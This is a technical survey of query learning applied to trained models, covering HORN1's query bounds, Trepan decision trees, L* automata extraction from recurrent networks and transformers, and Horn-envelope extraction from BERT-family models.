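Whenever a stored input violates a target rule, no earlier input in the list meets all the conditions of that rule. Two stored inputs therefore never violate the same target rule. The target rejects every stored input, so each one violates at least one rule, and a target with m rules leads to at most m stored inputs.

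To see why the property holds, suppose a new counterexample x violates a target rule C, and some stored s has all of C's conditions. Then x ∩ s violates C, so the target rejects it. x ∩ s must also be smaller than s. Otherwise x would have every feature of s, and so would meet every condition of the rule for s. The conclusions of that rule still include C's conclusion, or ⊥, because no accepted input could have caused HORN1 to delete it. But x lacks C's conclusion, so the hypothesis would already reject x, and x would not be a counterexample. HORN1 therefore shrinks s or an earlier stored input instead of adding x to the list.

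Shrinking a stored input also preserves the property. If x ∩ s violates C, then x or s violates C. If s does, no earlier input has all of C's conditions, because the property held before. If x does, no earlier input has them either; if one did, HORN1 would have shrunk it or an input before it instead of s. The property still holds for inputs later in the list, because s only loses features.

The query bounds follow by counting. Let n be the number of features.

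- Each rejected counterexample either adds a stored input, which happens at most m times, or removes at least one feature from a stored input, which happens at most n times for each. That makes at most m(n + 1).
- Each accepted counterexample replaces a ⊥ or deletes at least one conclusion. This happens at most n times per rule, or mn times in total.
- Adding the final "yes" gives at most m(2n + 1) + 1 equivalence queries.
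- Each rejected counterexample leads to at most m membership queries, one per stored input, so there are at most m²(n + 1).

For the target above, the limits are 19 equivalence queries and 20 membership queries, and the run used seven and two. With 22 features and ten rules, the limits rise to 451 and 2,300. The earlier version of the algorithm restored every possible conclusion whenever a stored input changed, and its limit for the same 22 features and ten rules is 53,131 equivalence queries. HORN1 does not restore refuted conclusions, because an input that refutes a conclusion also refutes it for any smaller set of conditions. Arias and Balcázar believed further improvement was possible, but left open whether the algorithm is optimal.

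Random tests account for most of the computation when the teacher is a network. With ε = δ = 0.05, 451 tests on the logarithmic schedule can take about 120,000 draws, compared with at most 2,300 membership queries.

### Why one kind of query is not enough

Horn formulas include Angluin's single-point targets. For example, "a and not b" consists of the rules "→ a", which has no conditions, and "b → ⊥". Learning Horn formulas with membership queries alone can therefore again take exponentially long.

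Equivalence queries alone are not enough either. Angluin proved this in 1990 for CNF formulas, and the targets in her proof are simple enough that it covers Horn formulas too. In terms of Horn rules, each target forbids a few combinations of features, such as a ∧ b ∧ c → ⊥. Whatever Horn formula the learner proposes, provided it doesn't have too many rules, the teacher can find an uninformative counterexample:

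- If some rule in the hypothesis has few conditions, the teacher returns the input with just those features. The hypothesis rejects it. Nearly all possible targets accept it, because so few features rarely include a forbidden combination.
- If every rule has many conditions, removing a few well-chosen features takes at least one condition away from each rule. The teacher returns the input with all the remaining features. The hypothesis accepts it, but nearly all possible targets reject it, because it almost always includes a forbidden combination.

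Either way, the answer eliminates hardly any targets. With 10,000 features, targets of 30 rules with six conditions each, and hypotheses of at most 1,000 rules, each counterexample eliminates fewer than one in 30 billion targets. The learner may therefore need more than 30 billion equivalence queries, whereas HORN1 needs fewer than ten million equivalence and membership queries combined.

Angluin pointed out that her result does not rule out PAC learning from random examples. According to *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (ten Cate, 2026), no efficient learner that must output a Horn formula can PAC learn Horn formulas this way unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently. Finding a Horn formula that fits a sample is easy, but the class is so rich (its VC dimension for 22 features is at least 705,432) that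 the fit may be little evidence of accuracy on new examples. Efficient PAC learning is possible with membership queries, by running HORN1 with random tests.

Membership queries help much less with richer rules. Angluin and colleagues showed that if a rule's conclusion can contain two alternatives, as in "if a then b or c", using membership queries to learn the rules is as hard as using them to learn CNF formulas in general.

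### What a sampled test can miss

When the teacher is a network, random tests replace the equivalence queries in the run above. At query 4, the hypothesis is ab → cd, which disagrees with the target only on ac. With ε = δ = 0.05, Angluin's schedule gives the fourth test 116 draws from D. If D is uniform over the 16 inputs, all 116 draws miss ac with probability about 0.0006, so the run almost certainly continues as before.

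Now suppose that ac has probability 0.001 under D and the other 15 inputs are equally likely. The probability that all 116 draws miss ac is 0.999^116, or about 0.89, and if they do, the learner stops with ab → cd. The error is then 0.001, a fiftieth of what the guarantee allows, but the learner has not found one of the two target rules.

Running the learner again can expose such a gap. Complete runs always end with the same rules, so if two runs give different results, at least one stopped early. Matching results don't prove that the runs were complete, since both may have missed ac.

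If a network rejects few inputs, the learner may find no rules. When the network rejects 1% of the inputs drawn from D, the initial hypothesis passes a first test of 74 draws about 48% of the time. *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations* (Persia and Ozaki, 2022) reports this problem for a variant of the algorithm on a network with 204 input variables. When the samples were too small, the tests often found no counterexample, and the run ended with few or no rules.

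Missed counterexamples can also leave false rules in place. *On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases* gives an example with 13 airlines and the nine regions they served. The target accepts a set of regions if those are exactly the regions that some group of the airlines all served, and an exact description takes 13 rules. With ε = δ = 0.1, one run found 12 of them. The remaining rule still had the conclusion ⊥ (false), so it excluded any airline that served Africa, Latin America, Asia Pacific, Mexico, Europe, the United States and Canada. Lufthansa served all seven, but its set of regions is only one of 512 possible sets and never came up in the run. A run with ε = 0.5 excluded airlines that served both Europe and Asia Pacific, although ten of the 13 did, and its error was still only about 0.11.

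*Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* points out that a formula that rejects everything can meet the bound when the target accepts very few inputs. "Always 0" meets it in the same way for a target with a single exception. Consider a network that accepts an input if it has at most one of the five birth periods, one of the nine locations and one of the eight occupations. It accepts 6 · 10 · 9 = 540 of the 4,194,304 inputs, and describing it takes 74 Horn rules, one for each forbidden pair. Rejecting everything has an error of 0.013% under the uniform distribution. HORN1 would not propose that formula, because the network accepts the input with no features, but it could stop with most of the 74 rules missing, since twelve well-chosen rules bring the error down to 3.75%.

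The same paper proposes a stricter measure of error, the probability that the two sets of rules lead to different conclusions from a random set of features. This excludes some poor approximations, but in the example with 540 accepted inputs, a hypothesis that rejects every input still has an error of only 0.013%.

When ε is small, sampled runs can recover nearly all the rules. *On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases* tested this on 3,939 randomly generated datasets with ten features each. At ε = 0.01, on average 99.9% of the extracted rules were true, and 99.9% of the true rules followed from the extracted ones. Both figures fell as ε grew. However, ten features allow only 1,024 different inputs, and at ε = 0.01 the tenth test in a run draws at least 1,000 samples. With 22 features, 1,000 samples would cover less than 0.03% of the possible inputs.

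## From 1994: the network as teacher of trees and automata

The rule-extraction methods available in the early 1990s mostly searched for rules by testing one candidate after another. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) treated extraction as a learning problem in which the network labels any input the learner submits. Their method extracted conjunctions and "m-of-n" rules, which apply when at least m of n conditions hold. It was more efficient than conventional search.

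*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) explains that the 1994 method relied on *subset queries*. A subset query tests whether the network gives the same answer on every input in a region, for example whether "nurse → she" has any exceptions. If the network has a single layer of weights and outputs "she" when the weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold, the analyst only needs to check one sentence, the one that combines "nurse" with the birth period and the location that have the lowest weights. If its sum exceeds the threshold, so do the sums for the other 44 sentences about nurses. This shortcut doesn't work for networks with hidden layers, and the methods then available for multilayer networks could often confirm only very specific rules. Craven therefore switched to membership queries, which require less computation and work with almost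 any kind of model.

### Trepan

The result was Trepan, which extracts decision trees. Craven and Shavlik published it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). Standard tree learners such as C4.5 split a fixed set of training examples into smaller and smaller groups, so they choose the questions near the bottom of a tree from very few examples. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets describes 303 heart patients, and four even splits would leave only about 19 in each group. Trepan can generate more inputs and use the network to label them, so it always has enough examples to choose each question.

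1. Label all training examples with the network's answers, ignoring the true labels.
2. Pick the leaf where another question could raise fidelity most. The score is the estimated share of inputs that reach the leaf, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. Draw new inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to this leaf, until at least 1,000 inputs are available there, and label them with the network.
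4. Choose the question that best separates the classes. It may be an m-of-n question, such as "do at least two of these three conditions hold?"
5. Leave a node as a leaf if the network very probably gives the same answer on nearly all inputs that reach it. Stop altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

Trepan draws a new input one feature at a time, using the frequencies in the training data, so it can produce combinations that never occur in practice. Craven applied Trepan to a set of twenty networks that jointly diagnosed faults in telephone lines, where many features depend on one another. Fidelity was 89.3% with the generated inputs and over 95% without them. Drawing inputs uniformly instead produced trees with poor fidelity in some of the other domains.

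### Why a measured fidelity was not yet a guarantee

Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity as the share of held-out test examples on which the tree and the network agreed.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
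| Party of members of Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Trees trained to imitate the network were more accurate than trees that C4.5 learned directly from the data, although the difference was not statistically significant on the promoter dataset. On that dataset, the imitating trees matched the true labels more often than they matched the network's predictions.

These fidelity figures come from small test sets. For heart disease, Craven and Shavlik split the data into ten parts and extracted a separate tree for each, so 94.1% is an average over ten trees, each tested on about 30 patients. Even a tree that agreed with its network on all 30 could be certified only to have an error of at most 0.095 with 95% confidence. Certifying an error of at most 0.05 at the same confidence would take 59 agreements with no disagreements.

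Trepan's rule for leaves looks more like a PAC test. It has parameters ε and δ, both set to 0.05 in these experiments, and it turns a node into a leaf if the probability is below δ that more than a fraction ε of the inputs there belong to another class. But this doesn't bound the error of the whole tree:

- The inputs come from Trepan's own model of the data. Craven notes that PAC guarantees require draws from the actual distribution.
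- When the tree reaches 15 questions, Trepan stops, even if some leaves have not passed the test.
- Each leaf may fail with probability 0.05, and a tree with 15 questions has 16 leaves, so the risks can add up to 0.8.
- The formula for the number of inputs relies on an approximation. It requires 52 matching answers, which lets through a leaf with an error of 0.05 about 6.9% of the time.

Where unlabelled data is plentiful, as with DNA sequences or a robot's sensor recordings, the analyst can solve the first problem simply by drawing real inputs from that data and labelling them with the network.

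Theory was less helpful. In 1993 Nader Bshouty had proved that decision trees over yes/no features can be learned exactly with membership and equivalence queries, and replacing the equivalence queries with random tests turns his algorithm into a PAC learner. But the algorithm outputs three-level circuits of "and" and "or" instead of trees. Its running time also depends on the size of the smallest tree that matches the target exactly, which can be enormous even if a small tree matches it almost everywhere. Craven left open under what assumptions Trepan, or a modified version of it, could be proved to learn efficiently. In 2024 Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues sought a guarantee with TREPAC, a PAC version of Trepan.

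### How L* learns an automaton

Trees suit inputs with a fixed list of features. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a string of any length, one symbol at a time, and updates a list of numbers called its state vector after each symbol. A finite automaton also reads a string one symbol at a time, but it moves between a fixed number of states instead of updating a vector. The standard algorithm for learning automata is L*, from Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). It keeps the answers to its membership queries in an *observation table*.

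For example, suppose a network accepts a string of a's and b's exactly when the number of a's is a multiple of three. Each row of the table represents a string, and each column represents an ending. A cell contains 1 if the network accepts the string followed by the ending, and 0 if it doesn't. L* treats strings with identical rows as leading to the same state.

L* starts with the empty string as its only ending. The network accepts the empty string and "b" but rejects "a", so "a" needs a second state. The network also rejects "aa" and "ab", so nothing yet distinguishes them from "a". L* so far has two states, and it proposes a two-state automaton that accepts exactly the strings with no a's.

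The string "aaa" is a counterexample because the network accepts it and the proposed automaton rejects it. The automaton puts "a" and "aa" in the same state, but adding another "a" to each gives "aa", which the network rejects, and "aaa", which it accepts. L* therefore adds the ending "a" as a new column in its table to separate the two strings.

| String | Followed by nothing | Followed by "a" | Conclusion |
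|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | state 1 |
| a | 0 | 0 | state 2 |
| aa | 0 | 1 | state 3 |
| b | 1 | 0 | back to state 1 |
| ab | 0 | 0 | back to state 2 |
| aaa | 1 | 0 | back to state 1 |
| aab | 0 | 1 | back to state 3 |

The row for "aa" now differs from the others, so it becomes a third state. The last four rows give the remaining transitions. For instance, "aaa" has the same row as the empty string, so reading an a in state 3 leads back to state 1. This automaton is correct, and L* found it with 11 different membership queries and two equivalence queries.

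If random tests replace the equivalence queries, the first hypothesis is easy to refute. It is wrong on 340 of the 1,024 strings of length ten, so sampling strings of that length uniformly finds a counterexample in about three draws on average. Each counterexample adds at least one state to the hypothesis, so learning a target with n states takes at most n equivalence queries.

The table also gives a minimum number of states that does not depend on random tests. If two rows differ, the network classifies their strings differently when a particular ending is added to both, so an automaton that matches the network exactly must put the two strings in different states. If L* has found 100 different rows, such an automaton needs at least 100 states.

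### Counterexamples from inside a recurrent network

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) used L* with trained RNNs as teachers. Random sampling can take a long time to find a counterexample once the automaton and the network are similar, so they used the network's state vectors to help find counterexamples.

They divide the space of possible state vectors into regions and treat each region as one state of a second, rough automaton. They then follow strings through this automaton and the hypothesis from L* at the same time, starting with the shortest. Two kinds of conflict can occur:

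- The network and the hypothesis classify a string differently. The string is then a counterexample.
- Two strings end in the same region but in different states of the hypothesis. L* never proposes an automaton with redundant states, so there is some ending for which the hypothesis classifies the two strings differently. Weiss and colleagues run the network on both strings with this ending added. If either answer contradicts the hypothesis, they have a counterexample. If neither does, the network really does distinguish the strings, so the region is too coarse and they split it.

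The search begins with a single region. The first split can create up to 1,024 regions, because otherwise the search tends to accept automata that are much too small. Each later split adds only one. The search ends when the two automata agree, which doesn't prove that either matches the network.

The method worked well on simple languages. It recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages, whose automata have at most five states, in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata and allowed 30 seconds for each extraction. In 36 cases the extraction finished with exactly the language they had trained the network on. An older method, which cuts every dimension of the state space into equal intervals in advance, often produced over 60,000 states on such networks and didn't finish within 1,000 seconds.

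To compare their search with random sampling, Weiss and colleagues trained two common types of RNN, a GRU and an LSTM, to recognize balanced brackets in strings of letters and brackets. They allowed 400 seconds for each extraction. The random sampler tried up to 1,000 strings of each length, starting with the shortest.

| | Search with state vectors | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GRU: agreement with the network on its training strings | 99.98% | 87.12% |
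| GRU: deepest nesting the automaton handles | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM: agreement with the network on its training strings | 99.98% | 94.19% |
| LSTM: deepest nesting the automaton handles | 8 | 3 |

For the GRU, the search found ten counterexamples, each in 1.1 to 10.7 seconds. Most were one level deeper than the one before. The ninth was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, although it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Random sampling found two counterexamples, the second after 32.6 seconds, and neither exposed a mistake by the network.

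Random sampling did badly because deeply nested strings are rare. If the network handles brackets correctly, an automaton that handles only two levels of nesting is wrong only on balanced strings with three or more. Only about one in three million strings of ten symbols from this 28-symbol alphabet fits that description. A PAC test with uniform draws would almost certainly accept this automaton, and its error under that distribution would be tiny. But on the training strings, more than half of which were balanced, the automaton extracted from the GRU by random sampling had an error of about 13%.

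The difference was even larger for an LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but within seconds the search found that it also accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which contain no @ sign. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample beyond one that Weiss and colleagues had supplied at the start. But the search didn't lead to a usable automaton. After 178 seconds, L* proposed one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the next refinement ran out of time. By the argument about rows, no automaton with fewer than 134 states matches this network exactly.

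The search is much better at finding counterexamples, but when it finds no more, the automaton's error is still unknown. In one of the 54 experiments, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. A random test at the end of the search would probably have caught this, and whenever an automaton passed, the test would bound its error.

### PAC tests on recurrent networks, and runs that stop early

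Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, treated the network as a black box. Their algorithm constructs a probably approximately correct (PAC) automaton, using random tests in place of equivalence queries. They wanted automata that people could understand and verification tools could analyse. Mayr, Yovine and Visca, in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, later built on PAC automata learning to check whether RNNs meet given requirements. Zuurmond (2024), in *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, evaluated L* with PAC tests on RNNs trained on regular languages, which a finite automaton can recognize, and on context-free languages, which can also involve unlimited nesting.

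Mayr and Yovine use a bounded version of L*, which stops at a preset limit even if no automaton has passed a test. If an automaton passes before then, the usual guarantee applies, because the limit can only reduce the number of chances for a bad automaton to pass. If none passes, the observation table still gives a minimum size for any automaton that matches the network exactly, but the automaton L* returns could be wrong on most inputs.

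The analyst can still measure the error of that automaton on a fresh sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error is within α of the true error with probability at least 1 − γ if the sample contains at least

ln(2/γ)/(2α²)

independent draws. For α = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, this takes 18,445 draws. Certifying an error of at most 0.01 takes only 299, but that test requires complete agreement, and an automaton from an interrupted run is unlikely to manage it.

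### When no finite automaton fits

L* never runs out of states to find when the target language is not regular. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* examines what L* produces when it is interrupted on such a language. The experiments use Kearns and Vazirani's variant of L* and artificial targets instead of neural networks. The researchers create each target by generating a random automaton with roughly 20 to 60 states and then disturbing it.

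A random process generates each test string. It starts with the empty string and, at each step, adds a random letter with probability 0.99 or stops with probability 0.01, so the average length is 99. Some choice of distribution is necessary because no distribution can make infinitely many strings equally likely.

In one experiment, the researchers flipped the target's answer on a small random share of strings and kept each flipped answer fixed for the rest of the run. They set ε = δ = 0.005 and capped each run at 250 rounds.

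| Share of answers flipped | Disagreement between extracted automaton and noisy target | Disagreement between extracted and original automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.3% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.17% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.006% |

The original automaton's error on the noisy target equals the share of flipped answers. With 1% of answers flipped, this automaton of at most about 60 states would have had an error of about 1%, but the learner's automata had an average error of 13.3%. In a related experiment with the same amount of noise, the extracted automata had an average of 183 states. The learner had added states to account for random exceptions, and these states made the automata wrong on many other strings. Noise below about 0.25% did little damage, and the extracted automata were closer to the original than the noisy target was.

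Most of these automata had never passed a test, because the runs usually continued to the limit. Angluin's schedule makes this almost inevitable. At ε = δ = 0.005, the 50th test uses 7,992 draws and requires agreement on all of them. If 0.1% of the answers are flipped and the learner proposes the original automaton, its error is a fifth of what the analyst allows, but it passes only about once in 3,000 runs. With the schedule that grows logarithmically, the 50th test uses 2,629 draws and the automaton passes about 7% of the time. An analyst who expects small exceptions would do better to measure each hypothesis's error and accept a few disagreements.

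The researchers also disturbed their automata systematically. They assigned a number to each letter and made the target also accept every string whose running total was zero or less. A finite automaton can't keep this total because the total can grow without limit. The extracted automata were no closer to the original than the disturbed target was. The researchers count this as a failure because their goal is to remove noise, whereas rule extraction aims to match the target with all its peculiarities. In the 22 cases where the original automaton and the target differed on 0.1% to 0.2% of strings, the extracted automaton averaged 0.12% error on the target, compared with 0.14% for the original. In the 14 cases with the largest differences, it did worse than the original, with 2.1% error compared with 1.2%.

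It is an open question which of these experiments is more relevant to neural networks. The study proves that random flips almost surely produce a language that no computer program can enumerate. A network is a program, so its deviations from a simple automaton are never random in this strict sense, though they may look random to the learner. The researchers suggested RNNs as a next step.

### Tree automata and transformers

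VPL* extracts grammars for nested languages, such as balanced brackets, from RNNs. Like Weiss and colleagues' method, it uses the network's internal state to search for counterexamples. This search doesn't work on transformers, because they have no single state vector that they update after each symbol. In November 2026, da Silva and Yovine replaced the internal search with a PAC test, so their method only needs to know whether the network accepts or rejects a string.

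Da Silva and Yovine represent a string of brackets as a tree. Each opening bracket becomes a node with two branches. The first contains whatever is inside the pair, and the second begins with the matching closing bracket, followed by the rest of the string. Reading the labels from the top down and from left to right gives back the string. Trees that break this pattern usually correspond to mismatched strings. Several trees can give the same mismatched string, so they draw random trees instead of random strings.

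They assume that the test draws trees uniformly. As with strings, this is possible only up to some maximum size, and for the transformer they limited the depth to five. This choice largely determines what the guarantee covers. If a single leaf has depth zero, there are about 1.13 billion trees of depth five or less over one pair of brackets, and only 22 of them represent balanced strings, so a uniform random test will almost never include one. The learner can still discover the rules for balanced brackets through its own membership queries, but the PAC test provides almost no evidence that they are correct.

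da Silva and Yovine first tried the method on 15 grammars that accept only well-matched strings, with ε = δ = 0.005. The learned automata had at most four states. The runs used 30,655 membership queries in total, of which 24,228 concerned mismatched strings, and the targets correctly rejected all of those.

For the bracket transformer, they set ε = δ = 0.05. Its extracted automaton grew from two states to 53 once they also ran the transformer on mismatched strings. The two-state automaton took 136 membership queries and gave the correct two-rule grammar for balanced brackets, while the 53-state automaton took 13,594 queries. In 12,001 queries about mismatched strings, the transformer accepted the string 9,535 times (79%). The string had too many closing brackets in 4,464 of these cases and too many opening brackets in 5,071.

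A single accepted string of this kind proves that no grammar for well-matched strings describes the transformer completely. But the 79% figure does not estimate how often the transformer accepts mismatched strings in general, because the learner chose most of its queries in response to earlier answers. Da Silva and Yovine point out that estimating that rate would require a separate sample of mismatched strings from a fixed distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 draws would give the rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Da Silva and Yovine also tested a second transformer that reads strings only from left to right. It rejected every non-empty string in their sample, and the extracted automaton had a single state.

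## 2022–2023: Horn rules from neural networks and BERT

HORN1 assumes that some set of Horn rules describes the target exactly, but this is rarely true of a trained network. In two studies from the University of Bergen, Persia and Ozaki kept the assumption and trained their network on labels generated by Horn rules, while Blum and colleagues changed the algorithm to handle any yes/no function.

### Inputs with unknown values

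Persia and Ozaki work with *partial interpretations*, inputs that mark each feature as true, false or unknown. A set of rules accepts such an input if the unknown values can be filled in without violating a rule. The learner can therefore check a whole rule with one membership query. To test whether "horse ∧ wings → pegasus" holds, it submits an input in which horse and wings are true, pegasus is false and everything else is unknown. If the target rejects this input, every way of completing it violates some rule, so "horse ∧ wings → pegasus" holds. Their algorithm, LRN*, finds the conclusions of its rules with such queries, whereas HORN1 relies on counterexamples.

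The shortcut works only if the network accepts an input with unknown values exactly when it accepts at least one completion of that input. Training can make a network approximate this behavior but can't guarantee it. Where the network deviates, LRN* may extract a rule that the network violates on some complete inputs.

For their experiment, Persia and Ozaki used the records of 165 patients with liver cancer. About 10% of the values were missing, and only eight records were complete. They divided each numerical feature into low, middle and high ranges, which gave 102 yes/no variables. Because Horn rules have no negated conditions, Persia and Ozaki added a variable for the negation of each, making 204 in total. They turned the records into rules, generated 200 partial inputs that violated a rule and 200 that didn't, and searched 4,080 network configurations for the most accurate one.

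Because they knew the original rules, they could measure each source of error. The network disagreed with the original rules on 6.0% of inputs, and the extracted rules disagreed with the network on 5.8%. The extracted rules disagreed with the original ones on 9.2%, less than the possible maximum of 11.8%, the sum of the two errors. A decision tree extracted from the same network came slightly closer to the original rules (8.4%), but took 120 hours to extract, compared with 60 for the rules.

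These percentages are less impressive than they look, because most random partial inputs violate no rule, so accepting every input would also agree with the network fairly often. LRN* did recover 20 of the original rules, but they are hard to read because they have around 40 conditions each.

### A sample size of 10^60

Persia and Ozaki calculated the size of each random test as (1/ε) log₂(|H|/δ), where |H| is the number of possible Horn formulas. For n variables, |H| is about 2 to the power C(n, n/2), where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the variables. When n = 204, the formula requires more than 10^60 examples. They considered this infeasible and replaced the exponent with n^2.1, which reduces the sample to about 70,800/ε.

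The larger sample was unnecessary, because the number of examples needed doesn't depend on |H| when each test uses fresh inputs. With at most 100 equivalence queries and δ = 0.05 split equally among them, 7.6/ε fresh examples per test are enough. Persia and Ozaki's samples were about 9,300 times as large.

Even so, these tests give no guarantee for the extracted rules. Rules that disagree with the network on 5.8% of inputs have practically no chance of passing a test with over 70,000 draws from the same distribution. The run must therefore have stopped at its limit of 100 equivalence queries. Persia and Ozaki's separate comparison used twice as many inputs as one test, so it still gives a good estimate of the error if those inputs were a random sample.

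### A run that never ends

If the network isn't Horn, raising the limit may not help. Blum and colleagues show this with four features and a target that consists of the rule a → ⊥ and the clause "b or c". The target accepts bd and cd but rejects their intersection, d, which no Horn formula can do.

Here is how the earlier version of HORN1 behaves if the teacher chooses its counterexamples badly.

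| Equivalence query | Counterexample and target's value | Next hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (accept everything) | d: 0 | d → a, d → b, d → c, d → ⊥ |
| 2 | bd: 1 | d → b |
| 3 | cd: 1 | accept everything |

After three queries the learner is back where it started, and the teacher can return d again. HORN1 has a different problem on the same inputs. It weakens d → ⊥ to d → b and then has to delete b, which leaves a rule with no conclusion. Blum and colleagues point out that such a rule has no meaning, so HORN1 isn't well defined for this target.

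Random tests don't solve this problem. Every Horn formula is wrong on at least two of the 16 inputs, because a formula that accepts bd and cd must also accept d, and likewise one that accepts b and c must also accept the empty input. If all inputs are equally likely, the error is therefore at least 12.5%. With ε = 0.05, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the run will continue until someone stops it.

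### Setting the exceptions aside

The algorithm of Blum and colleagues keeps every accepted counterexample it has seen and uses them to recognize inputs like d. If a stored input that the target rejects turns out to be the intersection of inputs that the target accepts, no Horn rule can exclude it without also excluding one of those accepted inputs. Blum and colleagues call such an input a *non-Horn* example. The learner moves it to a separate list and adds a clause that excludes only that input. The clause has all the input's features as conditions and all the other features as alternatives in the conclusion. For d, it is d → a ∨ b ∨ c.

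The rest of the algorithm follows HORN1. Each stored input that isn't on the list of exceptions supplies the conditions of a Horn rule, whose conclusions are the features shared by all accepted inputs that meet those conditions. If there are no such inputs yet, the conclusion is ⊥. The algorithm uses a rejected counterexample to shrink a stored input where possible, with the extra requirement that the smaller input isn't already on the list of exceptions.

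On the target above, a run might go as follows.

| Equivalence query | Counterexample and target's value | What the learner does | Next hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (accept everything) | d: 0 | stores d | d → ⊥ |
| 2 | bd: 1 | weakens the rule for d | d → b |
| 3 | cd: 1 | finds that bd ∩ cd = d and lists d as an exception | d → a ∨ b ∨ c |
| 4 | ab: 0 | stores ab | ab → ⊥, d → a ∨ b ∨ c |
| 5 | ac: 0 | asks about a, which the target rejects, and replaces ab with a | a → ⊥, d → a ∨ b ∨ c |

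The Horn part of the hypothesis is now a → ⊥, and the algorithm outputs only this part. This part is the target's Horn envelope, the strongest set of Horn rules that the target satisfies. Blum and colleagues prove that, if the answers are truthful, the algorithm always ends with the envelope, written with the fewest possible rules.

Their equivalence query is less strict than the usual one because the teacher may answer "yes" as soon as the hypothesis and the target have the same envelope, even if they still disagree on some inputs, as they do here on the empty input. With a network as the teacher, this condition cannot be checked. The random test can only compare the full hypothesis with the network's outputs, so it may return the empty input as another counterexample. The learner would then shrink a to the empty input and temporarily lose the rule a → ⊥. Once it learns that b is accepted,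 it would list the empty input as an exception and have to find a → ⊥ again.

### How many queries, and why the number can explode

Let |V| be the number of features, |env| the number of rules in the envelope, and k the number of inputs that the target rejects although they are intersections of accepted inputs. In the example, k = 2, for d and the empty input. The algorithm needs at most

(2|V| + 1)(|env| + k)

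equivalence queries, not counting the final "yes", and at most (|V| + 1)(|env| + k)² membership queries. The counting argument is the one for HORN1, except that a stored input now corresponds either to a rule of the envelope or to one of the k exceptions. If the target is Horn, k is zero and the bound is the same as HORN1's.

But k can be very large even for a simple function. Suppose a network has 26 features and accepts an input if at least 13 of them are present, which is a single m-of-n test of the kind Trepan uses. Every input with fewer than 13 features is an intersection of accepted ones, so the envelope contains no rules and accepts everything, which is wrong on 42% of the inputs. The learner may have to list all 28,354,132 exceptions, and the bound rises to 1.5 billion equivalence queries. Blum and colleagues quote a similar warning from Dechter and Pearl, who noted in 1992 that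 any Horn approximation is poor if adding the intersections makes the set of accepted inputs much larger. The algorithm is slow on such targets, and a faster one would still produce an uninformative answer.

Blum and colleagues also prove that learning envelopes efficiently is at least as hard as learning arbitrary CNF formulas efficiently. Their proof adds a feature for the negation of each original feature. The clause "nurse or dancer" isn't Horn, but it is equivalent to the Horn rule "not-nurse ∧ not-dancer → ⊥". The proof can therefore translate any CNF formula into Horn rules over twice as many features, plus the requirement that exactly one feature of each pair, such as "nurse" and "not-nurse", be present. That requirement includes clauses such as "nurse or not-nurse", which aren't Horn, so the translated formula isn't Horn either. Its envelope still contains all the translated rules,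 however, so translating the envelope back gives the original formula.

Suppose someone had an efficient learner for envelopes and wanted to learn a CNF formula. They could run the learner on the translated formula and answer its queries themselves:

- If it asks about an input with both or neither of some pair, they answer "no".
- Any other input corresponds to an ordinary one, so they pass the membership query on to the teacher of the original formula.
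- They translate each hypothesis back, submit it to that teacher and translate the counterexample for the learner.

The learner would then find the envelope, and with it the CNF formula.

Earlier methods for envelopes relied on information that a network doesn't supply. Some needed a complete description of the accepted inputs. The method of Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2019) learns from a domain expert who can say whether a proposed rule follows from the envelope. A network that classifies complete inputs can't answer that question in one step, because the answer depends on many inputs.

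### What the bound costs in examples

For a network with 26 features, an envelope of 20 rules and k = 0, the bound is 53 · 20 = 1,060 equivalence queries and 10,800 membership queries. Replacing each equivalence query with a random test at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 gives these totals if every test runs to its full length.

| Risk allowed in test i | Examples in test 1,060 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| δ/2^i (Angluin) | about 7,400 | about 3.9 million |
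| δ/(i(i + 1)) | 170 | about 159,000 |
| δ/1,060, with the limit fixed in advance | 100 | 106,000 |

The last row requires the analyst to know the number of rules and exceptions before the run, and analysts usually don't. They can safely guess a limit, though, because the guarantee still holds for a run that passes a test before reaching that limit, as with the bounded version of L*.

### Four language models as teachers

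Blum and colleagues applied their approach to BERT-base and BERT-large, and to RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, which are variants of BERT trained with a different procedure. They used the template about birth period, location and occupation, and encoded each input with 26 features: five periods, nine locations, ten occupations and two genders. An input could have at most one feature of each kind. If it had no location, for example, the template read "an unknown place". A membership query returned "yes" if the pronoun the model predicted matched the gender in the input.

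Blum and colleagues replaced each equivalence query with a batch of random inputs, whose size they don't report. They limited each run to 50, 100 or 200 equivalence queries and repeated each setting ten times per model.

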